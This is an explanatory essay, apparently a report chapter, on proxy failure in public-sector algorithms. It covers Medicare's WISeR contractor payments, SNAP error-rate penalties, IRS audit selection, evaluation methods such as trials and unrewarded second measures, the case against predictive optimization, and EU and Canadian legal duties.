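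In an invented example, a caseworker in a benefits office works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She can check claims for overpayments, which her manager can count, or help entitled people with their applications, which nobody counts. Spending t hours on either task is worth 10√t to the public, so the first few hours on each do the most good. She has no financial reason to favour either task, so she splits her time equally, as her manager asks. The manager then introduces a bonus for each overpayment she finds.

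| Pay | Hours checking | Hours helping | Value of checking | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 45 | 89 |
| Salary plus bonus | 50 | 0 | 71 | 71 |

The caseworker now works ten more hours, and the measured task improves by 58 per cent, but the total value of her work falls by a fifth. The example assumes that she finds both tasks equally tiring and doesn't mind which she does, so even a small bonus leads her to spend all her time checking. A caseworker who cared about applicants would probably keep helping some of them.

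Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any task that competes with it for time. An employer who can divide the work can instead give the measurable tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to someone on a salary.

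### How Medicare pays its WISeR contractors

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has traditionally required advance approval for few treatments. In January 2026 it began a six-year test called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The test covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One private company in each state reviews requests, using AI and its own clinicians. Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

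The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of the savings. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company earns the following for each advance request it refuses, as long as the refusal stands:

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the service. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since those savings are not due to WISeR. The multiplier q is 1 if the company's quality score is at least 85 per cent, 0.95 if it is 60 to 84 per cent and 0.9 if it is lower. The company earns nothing for an approval.

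If a service costs $2,000 and d is 10 per cent, a refusal earns the company $450, or $405 with the worst quality score. A company that dropped from the top quality band to the bottom would therefore break even by making 11 per cent more refusals that were not overturned. Some services cost far more. Medicare spent an average of $21,200 each time a patient received a skin substitute in 2024, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. At that price and the same discount, one refusal could earn a company about $4,770.

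CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal of an advance request. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The company pays for each new review but can earn only one payment per patient for a service. It loses that payment if it later approves the request within the permitted period or if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can end a company's participation.

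Most of these safeguards work only if somebody contests the refusal. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the service and submitted a claim. If a patient gives up after a refusal, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its payment unless an audit finds the error.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, refusing unnecessary care is the task with the strong reward. Approving necessary care quickly is a competing task, and it affects a company's pay mainly through a multiplier that can reduce that pay by at most a tenth.

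### The case for WISeR and its first results

CMS has good reason to look for waste. According to the Federal Register notice announcing the model (2025), about a quarter of all American health spending is wasteful. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors and suppliers earn more by providing more. KFF found that average Medicare spending each time a patient received a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. CMS also hoped that AI would speed up decisions, because some private Medicare plans had reported almost instant approval in clear cases.

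CMS expects a decision within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. EFF says two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, which covers Washington State, refused more requests than it approved.

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, reports that answers to the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days on average, up from one to three days. Washington's state hospital association says patients now wait four to eight weeks for procedures that used to have a two-week wait. The senator opposes the model, and hospitals lose income when companies refuse care, but the complaints are credible because CMS itself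 ordered Virtix to produce a plan for meeting its deadlines, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports.

A rushed launch explains the delays better than the payment formula does, since a company earns nothing from a request it has not decided. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It would have earned nothing from those approvals.

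The formula is a more likely influence on refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the model, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". DLA Piper notes that earlier Medicare audits, which also paid contractors contingency fees, led to refusals and a large backlog of appeals. But EFF says little is known about the companies' AI systems, so it is unclear whether their software favours refusal.

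The best figures on human review come from Texas. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that about 62 per cent of requests there received approval at first and 84 per cent did after a physician had reviewed the rest, so the review approved about 58 per cent of the requests that had not passed at first. The review evidently matters, but the first decisions were a poor guide to the final ones, perhaps because many requests lacked documents. The figures cover one state for a short period.

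Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the WISeR services in the six states with use in the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states, and the other services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the model showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

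This is strong evidence that the model reduces spending on these services, but refusing necessary care would reduce it too. Some of the missing treatments may also have been postponed until after June. Neprash says the study cannot show whether the care patients did not receive was "wasteful or necessary". To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients' health or have independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals.

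### What the SNAP error rate counts

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, helps poor American households buy food. The federal government has paid for the benefits, while the states decide who gets them and how much. To check the states' accuracy, reviewers re-examine a random sample of households that received benefits. The payment error rate is

(overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid,

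measured in dollars and leaving out errors below a small threshold. In Maryland, for example, overpayments came to 8.85 per cent of benefits and underpayments to 4.79 per cent, according to leppekja, in *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?* The state's error rate was therefore 13.64 per cent. This is not the share of households with a wrong payment, and it is not a fraud rate, since honest mistakes by families and caseworkers count as well.

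The rate leaves out families whom a state wrongly turns away, because the sample includes only families who receive benefits. Reviewers check refusals and terminations separately, and those results do not affect what a state owes under the new rules.

Those rules come from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. Starting in October 2027, the act will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their error rates are too high.

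| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

In the 2025 fiscal year, the national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62 per cent and all but ten states were above 6 per cent, Grocery Dive reports. *How states can improve SNAP payment accuracy*, by the non-profit U.S. Digital Response, estimates that two thirds of states will owe at least $100 million a year if they do not get below 6 per cent. Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 27 states, and says California alone could owe an extra $2 billion. Some states have warned that they may have to leave SNAP altogether.

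There is a reasonable argument for making states pay something. Debt Dispatch's *$10 Billion in Improper SNAP Payments Reflects the Program’s Broken Incentive Structure* points out that states run the programme while federal taxpayers pay more than 90 per cent of its cost, which gives states little reason to spend money on accuracy. Overpayments made up more than 87 per cent of the errors by value, or $8.8 billion.

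But the steps in the table create very strong incentives near each threshold. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits would owe $150 million at an error rate of 10.1 per cent and $100 million at 9.9 per cent, so removing $2 million of errors would save it $50 million. The law also postpones the charges for states with the highest error rates, roughly 13.3 per cent and above, so a state just below that threshold could have gained by making more mistakes.

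A state can lower its error rate without correcting any payments. Suppose an office pays 100 households $300 a month each. Twenty of them have irregular earnings, so it overpays ten by $150 each and underpays the other ten by the same amount. The errors total $3,000 out of $30,000, or 10 per cent. The office then asks these 20 households for so many documents that five of the overpaid and five of the underpaid lose their benefits, even though these ten are entitled to $300 each on average. The remaining errors are $1,500 out of $27,000, or 5.6 per cent. If the whole state did the same, its share of the cost would fall from 15 per cent to nothing, and half of the families with irregular earnings would lose their benefits.

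This example is invented, but states have manipulated the rate before. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their error reviews on a consultant's advice. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the new charges, reports that the number of recipients fell by 10 per cent or more in some states over a year, a larger drop than CBPP expected from the law's other cuts. This early evidence fits the prediction that states will turn away entitled families, but the totals cannot show how many of those who left were entitled.

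### The AI tools states are buying

States have to reduce errors with less federal help. From October 2026, the federal government pays 25 per cent of their administrative costs instead of 50, which makes software attractive compared with hiring staff. Rebecca Plevin reported on the resulting purchases for Proof News in November 2026. According to Marketplace's summary, states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for possible mistakes before benefits go out.

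Florida's legislative leaders set aside $4 million for a contract with an AI vendor, according to Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families get assistance*. Michigan has begun using AI to increase the number of cases it can review, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The software company SAS sells a product that estimates a state's error rate and looks for ways to reduce it, whether the errors come from mistakes or fraud.

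Such tools could help families. If software flags a wage that a caseworker has typed into the wrong box, the family gets the right amount and avoids a debt later. It could also find underpayments, which count towards the error rate just as overpayments do. The danger is that offices may close cases that are hard to verify. A caseworker can resolve a flag by phoning the employer, or by demanding more documents and closing the case when they do not arrive. Both lower the error rate, but closing the case takes less work. This harm is a prediction. To test it, states would need to record what happened to each flagged family, including those who dropped out.

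### Choosing whom to audit for tax

The choice of objective also affects whom an agency audits when it only wants to collect what people owe. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit few tax returns, and it can rank them in several ways. In an invented example, a low-income worker claiming a tax credit has an 80 per cent chance of an error averaging $1,000, and a wealthy business owner has a 30 per cent chance of an error averaging $20,000. Auditing the worker takes a $50 letter, while auditing the business owner takes $1,500 of an examiner's time.

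| Objective | Low-income worker | Business owner | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 80% | 30% | Worker |
| Expected money recovered | $800 | $6,000 | Business owner |
| Expected money per dollar spent | $16 | $4 | Worker |

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested such choices on IRS data from 2010 to 2014, which included random audits. When models predicted the size of the error in a return rather than whether it had one, audits shifted substantially from people with lower incomes to high earners and raised more revenue. Taking the cost of each audit into account shifted audits back towards people with low incomes, because the IRS usually audits them cheaply by post.

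The third objective is harder to dismiss than the first. In the example, an agency with a fixed budget could spend the $1,500 for one business audit on 30 letters instead, which would bring in $24,000. But 30 families would have to find their papers, and the return on the agency's money doesn't include their time.

The objective can also affect racial disparities. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide partly because the IRS does not record race, so the researchers had to infer it. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers.

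The researchers then simulated different objectives for choosing which of these claimants to audit. Selecting those who had underreported the most tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Their audit rates tended to be higher when the objective was to minimise the share of audits that find nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. An agency that minimises fruitless audits is maximising precision, which gives a $50 error the same weight as a $50,000 one.

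In 2023 the IRS said it would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on this credit and some others. That should mean fewer audit letters to low-income families, but only a new comparison of audit rates could show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

### Contract terms that could reduce the problem

CMS could make wrongful refusals unprofitable by charging companies a penalty as well as withholding their fee. Suppose a company earns a fee F for a wrongful refusal, and an appeal or audit overturns the refusal with probability p. If the company loses only its fee when a refusal is overturned, it still earns (1 − p)F on average, before the cost of reviews. To remove that gain, the penalty would have to be F(1 − p)/p, which is nine times the fee if p is 10 per cent. Auditing more refusals would raise p and allow a smaller penalty, and it would protect patients who do not appeal. Wrongful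 approvals would need checking too, or companies might approve everything to avoid penalties.

Medicare already uses a simpler arrangement for its regular claims contractors. CMS pays them for reviews based on what the reviews cost, according to a Senate record on Congress.wiki (2026). The contractors gain nothing from a refusal, but they also have less reason to look hard for waste. This arrangement is close to the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it seems the safer choice while nobody measures whether patients get the care they need.

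WISeR is also introducing exemptions for doctors who make at least ten requests in an assessment period and have at least 90 per cent of them approved. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) said in June that exemptions would begin in Washington State in July, but that many doctors would probably struggle to qualify, given the early approval rate in Texas. Exemptions should spare some patients a delay. However, the company whose decisions determine whether a doctor reaches 90 per cent earns money from refusals.

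For SNAP, Congress could replace the steps with a gradual scale, so that a tiny change in the error rate no longer moved tens of millions of dollars. It could also count as errors any benefits that states wrongly refuse. In the invented office, the ten families who lost their benefits were entitled to $3,000 in total. Adding this to both the errors and the total benefits due gives $4,500 out of $30,000, so the error rate would rise from 10 to 15 per cent instead of falling to 5.6. The office would then have a reason to help those families with their paperwork.

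## Methods for finding and limiting proxy failure

Counting wrongly refused benefits as errors would fix the SNAP measure, but it would record each error only after a family had lost food assistance. Agencies and schools can also look for proxy failure before they build a system, while they design it and once it is running. The best evidence is for randomised trials and for changing the outcome a system is trained to predict, while many of the other methods are sensible but untested.

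### Checking the label before building

A bad label is easiest to find before anyone has trained a model on it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests starting with an imaginary oracle that can answer any question about the future. A child-protection agency might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then lists the outcomes in its records and asks how each one differs from the oracle's answer, and for which families the difference is greatest.

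The agency should also check which families it can observe each outcome for. It records a second call to its hotline whether or not it investigated the first, but it records removals only for families it has investigated. If it tests a model only on those families, it won't learn how well the model works for the rest. Coston and colleagues cite a similar problem in consumer lending, where gaps in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among people who had received loans than among all applicants.

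Past help can also distort a label. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission. They were at lower risk because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Using the score to give them less care would have removed the reason for their low risk. A dropout model could make the same mistake with pupils who stayed in school because a tutor helped them.

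An agency can compare the label a model is trained to predict with a separate measure of the same thing, but this helps only if the two measures have different faults. Checking one teacher's marks against another's will not reveal a prejudice both teachers share. The agency can also train a model on each candidate label and compare whom the models select, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical spending with chronic illness as the label.

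That comparison is the best-tested of these checks. Coston and colleagues' list of questions is only an outline, and they say practitioners and the people affected still need to help develop it. Questions about labels also cannot reveal an outcome nobody thought to name, or show how people will behave once the label affects their lives.

### A checklist for a reading tutor

Suppose a primary school is considering an AI tutor that listens to seven-year-olds read aloud and chooses their next story. Before signing a contract, the staff could write down answers to a few questions.

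| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What do we want? | Pupils can read an unfamiliar story alone and explain what happened |
| What does the software record? | Minutes, stories finished, words it recognised, quiz answers |
| Whose reading does it record badly? | Pupils who never log in, or whose accent or speech it mishears |
| How could the numbers rise without better reading? | Easier stories, repeated stories, guessing from pictures |
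| What might get worse? | Time with books, time with the teacher, enjoyment of reading |
| What will we measure separately? | Each term, a teacher hears pupils read a new passage without the tutor |
| What result would make us stop? | No gain over similar classes after two terms |

Many pupils in the two American reading-platform trials never used the platform, so a school has to test every pupil who was supposed to use the tutor, including those with no usage log.

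The checklist's question about harm addresses a criticism of existing advice to schools. Bellwether, an education non-profit, recommends that schools draw up "logic models", charts that link a programme's inputs to its use and then to its results. Bradley Robinson (2025), in *NEPC Review*, agrees with Bellwether that login rates reveal little about learning. But he argues that its advice assumes schools should adopt AI and neglects what evaluators call "dark logic", meaning the harm a programme might do by accident. He also finds little evidence that logic models help schools assess AI. There is also little evidence that the checklist above helps, though it takes little effort to try.

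### Combining measures and limiting optimisation

Using several measures reduces the damage from random error. In the earlier example of extra tuition, averaging two equally noisy estimates with independent errors would raise the average gain from 1.46 to 1.68, out of a possible 2.06.

More measures also make it harder to neglect part of the goal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. But he warns that extra measures add little protection if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing more subjects does not help if pupils are cheating on the tests.

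A weighted index has a further weakness, which is that an optimiser will raise whichever part is easiest to raise. Suppose a developer scores the reading tutor as

0.6 × comprehension + 0.4 × stories finished,

with both measured in standard deviations. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, raising a measure by an amount a costs ca²/2 in effort. Comprehension is hard to improve, so its c is 6, while c for stories finished is only 0.5. The best choice of a is the weight divided by c, which raises comprehension by 0.1 and stories finished by 0.8. The index goes up by 0.38, and 84 per cent of that comes from stories finished, although comprehension has the larger weight. To make it worthwhile to raise both equally, the developer would have to give comprehension 12 times the weight of stories finished.

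The developer could instead require a minimum on every measure, so that extra stories cannot make up for poor comprehension. But more people would then fail by bad luck. If three measures each independently fail 10 per cent of good cases by mistake, about 27 per cent of good cases will fail at least one.

Limits on side effects work in a similar way. In the invented tutoring hour, a pupil learned 10 units if she worked unaided and 3 if she used hints throughout. Software designed to maximise correct answers, but required to leave her at least 40 minutes of unaided work, would leave her exactly 40, and she would learn about 7.7 units. The limit prevents most of the harm, but the software's objective doesn't reward going beyond it. Manheim gives a similar example from aviation, where a legal maximum on crews' working hours became a target for airlines.

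An agency can also limit how hard it optimises a measure, for example by paying a contractor for reaching a good standard with no bonus for exceeding it, though the contractor may then stop improving. Secret or randomly chosen measures are harder to game, but they seem unfair to the people being judged, and secret ones tend to leak. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which the designers try to cheat their own measure before launch. His advice is conceptual, and he reports no experiment comparing these methods. The manipulation-resistant scoring rule that researchers tried in Nairobi is one of the few methods tested in the field.

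### Trials and comparison groups

A randomised trial can reveal proxy failure even when nobody knows its cause. If pupils with the reading tutor finish more stories but read no better than pupils without it, the school can stop paying for the tutor without first working out whether the label, the hints or the story choice is at fault.

A district that plans to give every school the tutor can still run a trial by drawing lots to decide when each school starts. Suppose that 10 of its 30 schools begin in September, 10 in January and 10 the following September. In the spring, the district can compare the 20 schools that have the tutor with the 10 that do not. It has to compare schools in the same term, because seven-year-olds read better in summer than in winter whatever software they use.

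Such trials have to be large. Detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations with the usual 80 per cent chance takes about 1,400 pupils if a lottery assigns each pupil separately. If the lottery assigns whole schools, it takes about 230 schools, assuming that 50 pupils take part in each and that 15 per cent of the variation in scores lies between schools. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores can considerably reduce the number of schools needed, but a single school can rarely run a convincing trial alone. It can join a larger trial or ask the vendor for results from one.

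Trials also miss changes that take years. In Colombia, the manipulation of poverty scores grew over time, so a trial in the first few months would have found little of it. An agency can guard against this by keeping a small, randomly chosen comparison group after launch. When there are too few places for everybody, this need not reduce the number of people helped, because some would have gone without anyway.

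A trial should measure an outcome that the system was not optimising. The Turkish chatbot experiment showed harm only because pupils took an exam without the chatbot, and the Colorado trial of a child-protection tool was informative because it used hospital records. This is why trials are the best-tested safeguard. A limited pilot on live cases is weaker but still useful, and Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check after running one.

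### A measure that earns nobody a reward

Between trials, an agency can watch a second measure that has no effect on anyone's pay, grade or funding. When the rewarded measure rises and the second one does not, something has probably gone wrong. The patient survey that cast doubt on English hospitals' official waiting times was useful in this way because hospitals had little reason to influence it.

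For the reading tutor, the second measure could be how well pupils read a passage to a teacher each term. The vendor should not see the passages in advance, and the school should not use the results to judge the teacher. Testing a random sample of pupils would be enough to track the average, but not to identify which pupils are falling behind.

It is hard to keep rewards from being tied to a second measure used to check the first. Manheim describes a British phonics test for children in their first year of formal schooling, which researchers found useful for identifying children at risk of reading problems. The test soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. A second measure can also share the first one's faults, so a gap between the two is stronger evidence of failure than agreement is of success.

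### Why human review misses a wrong objective

Agencies often respond to concerns about a model by having a person approve each decision. This can catch unusual cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will correctly predict that he will stay at home, while a formula based only on past Fridays will not.

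A wrong objective is harder to spot because it affects ordinary cases too. This helps explain why the doctors in the health-care study corrected little of the bias. A reviewer who sees only the cases the model selected also never sees the people it missed. If she is asked to check whether a file supports the score, she is comparing the score with much the same records that produced it.

Reviewers also tire and learn to defer to the algorithm. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) lists decision fatigue and loss of expertise among the natural drawbacks of such systems. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to trust an algorithm's predictions over human judgement.

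Even a reviewer who recognises that a model is optimising the wrong measure may get no credit for it. Suppose she adds a patient to a care programme because the patient is very ill, although the model predicts low spending. The patient then has trouble getting appointments, so spending stays low. A manager who compares decisions with recorded spending will conclude that the model was right and the reviewer wrong.

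Review would be more useful if agencies gave reviewers some randomly chosen cases that the model had not selected, and looked for patterns in where reviewers disagreed with the model. It would probably also help if reviewers formed an opinion before seeing the score. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how people make decisions when shown a score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues, who studied risk scores for people awaiting trial, report agreement that this work needs new statistical methods (*Reply to the discussants of "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making"*, 2023).

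### Whether to predict at all

Wang and colleagues argue that many agencies should not be scoring individuals at all. Their term "predictive optimization" covers systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The dropout scores in Wisconsin and the Allegheny tool fit this definition. Robodebt and essay scoring do not, because Robodebt used a fixed rule and essay scoring copies the judgements of past markers.

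Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to developers' claims that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Two of the objections are poor labels and gaming. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as when a dropout score picks out pupils whom tutoring would not help.

Accuracy is also limited because the future depends on events that no record contains, and because a model may be used on people unlike those in its training data. One American pretrial tool was trained on 1.5 million cases, but in some places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of that in the training data. Courts there detained too many people as a result.

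The objection about fairness is partly mathematical. Suppose that, in two groups of 100 pupils, a red mark means a 60 per cent chance of dropping out and a green mark means 20 per cent. In group A, 50 pupils have a red mark, including 20 of the 60 who would graduate (33 per cent). In group B, 25 pupils have a red mark, including 10 of the 70 who would graduate (14 per cent). The marks mean the same thing in both groups, yet they wrongly flag a larger share of future graduates in A. When groups have different dropout rates, no imperfect score can avoid this kind of conflict.

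The last objection is that explaining decisions and hearing appeals takes staff time, which uses up much of the promised saving. People need both so that they can see and correct the data behind a decision.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and examined eight in detail, including a university dropout tool. They conclude that all seven objections apply to all eight examples. But for more than half of the 56 pairings of objection and example, their evidence was partial or circumstantial, which they attribute to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. They chose the eight based on how important and well documented they were, so the results don't show how common these faults are in other systems.

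Wang and colleagues say on their project website that people should consider any such system "illegitimate by default" unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws. They expect more justification from public bodies and for decisions that impose a burden or leave people no alternative. Instead of predicting, an agency could use simple categories, hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or provide the service to everyone who qualifies.

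### Replies to the case against prediction

Comparisons with human judgement provide the strongest evidence on the other side. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored American prisoners by counting how many of 21 favourable factors applied to them. Of the 68 men with at least 16 factors, one committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Recht cites a later review of 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 46 per cent of the comparisons and the experts in fewer than 6 per cent, while the two were about equally accurate in the rest.

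An agency that drops a model may therefore end up with less accurate decisions made by tired staff. But Recht explains that the comparison between formulas and people favours formulas almost by definition. It covers questions with a few possible answers, gives both sides the same data and judges them by their average score. A rule fitted to past averages should do well under those conditions. The result shows that formulas are good at predicting a label, but it doesn't show whether the label is the right one.

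Category rules also have faults. Wang and colleagues acknowledge an argument by Johnson and Zhang that officials rarely test whether such rules achieve their purpose, and that organised groups can lobby to have their own category included. Zezulka and Genin (2025) take a middle position, accepting predictions as a basis for distributing public goods if they can serve as reasons that officials and the public can discuss and broadly accept.

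The Colorado trial is another reason not to reject every score, since children seem to have been safer when experienced teams could consult one. Those teams were free to ignore the score, and Wang and colleagues say their objections apply less strongly the further a system is from deciding by prediction alone. Their demand that developers provide the evidence seems right when a score can lead to someone losing a benefit or being investigated. It is harder to justify for an inexpensive list that helps a counsellor decide whom to see first, where the worst likely result is a wasted appointment.

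### When more staff help more than better predictions

An agency that keeps its model still has to decide whether to spend money on improving it. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the benefit of a more accurate model with the benefit of screening more people. They divide the gain from screening more people by the gain from better prediction, and call the result the prediction-access ratio. The agency should expand screening if

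cost of more screening / cost of better prediction < prediction-access ratio.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20 per cent of people and has enough staff to visit 20 per cent. Its model explains 25 per cent of the variation in need. If need and predictions are normally distributed, the formula from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues gives these results.

| | Share of people visited | Variation explained | Share of the worst-off found |
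|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Better model | 20% | 35% | 49% |
| More staff | 30% | 25% | 58% |

The extra visits add about 14 percentage points and the better model about 5.5. The agency should therefore hire more staff unless the extra visits would cost more than about 2.5 times as much as the better model.

Better prediction is more useful when a model explains almost nothing or is already nearly perfect. In the first case, a little work can improve the model a great deal. In the second, further accuracy helps if the agency can visit about as many people as are in need. Most public systems seem to fall between these extremes, where the capacity to visit more people usually achieves more than better prediction.

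Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to test how well a model could identify people at risk of long-term unemployment, which Germany defines as more than a year out of work. They trained the model on people who had become unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those who did so in 2015. It explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed out of work. About 15 per cent of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Screening the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28 per cent of these cases, and screening a quarter would have found 56 per cent. To find three quarters, an employment office would have had to screen about 40 per cent of all jobseekers.

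They also tried a decision tree with only four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper. It found 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. An office could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to anyone who asked.

The analysis assumes that screening somebody who does not need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for a fraud check or a child-protection visit. The analysis also counts how many people the agency finds rather than how many it helps. The researchers simulated the better models by shrinking the existing model's errors. Still, few agencies seem to make even this simple comparison before paying for a more complex model.

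Another alternative to scoring individuals is to choose whole schools or districts. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Shirali and colleagues that individual scores do better only when inequality between these units is low and the budget is large. That fits the Wisconsin results, since dropout there is concentrated in a few poor cities.

### Legal duties in the European Union and Canada

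The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats many of these systems as high-risk. In education, the category includes AI that decides on admission, evaluates what pupils have learned, or assesses what level of education a person should receive. It also includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

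Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will have to assess how such a system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. People will be able to ask for an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

Two of the documentation duties come close to addressing proxies. Developers must state what the system is designed to optimise and set out their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer that used medical spending as a label for illness would therefore have to put that assumption in writing, where a regulator could question it.

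The Act does not explicitly require anyone to run a trial or show that improving the measure a system optimises leads to the intended outcome. Developers must test a system against measures that suit its intended purpose, but they choose those measures themselves. A regulator could argue that spending is an unsuitable measure for a system sold to find the sickest patients. Nobody will know how well that argument works until the duties apply and regulators or courts have considered some cases. The Act's emphasis on human oversight also offers limited protection, because reviewers tend to miss a wrong objective.

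Coston and colleagues note that since 2019 Canada has required government agencies to complete an impact assessment when they use an algorithm, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels, and systems with more serious effects need outside review and more human involvement. Officials must also explain why the department wants to automate the decision and which public needs the system will meet.

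The directive also covers systems that apply fixed rules, whereas the EU's definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably fall under the Canadian directive but not the EU's AI Act. However, the directive is an internal policy for federal departments, so it does not bind the provinces, which run Canada's schools and most of its social assistance. It requires departments to monitor results but, like the AI Act, does not require them to test a system on the intended outcome before using it.
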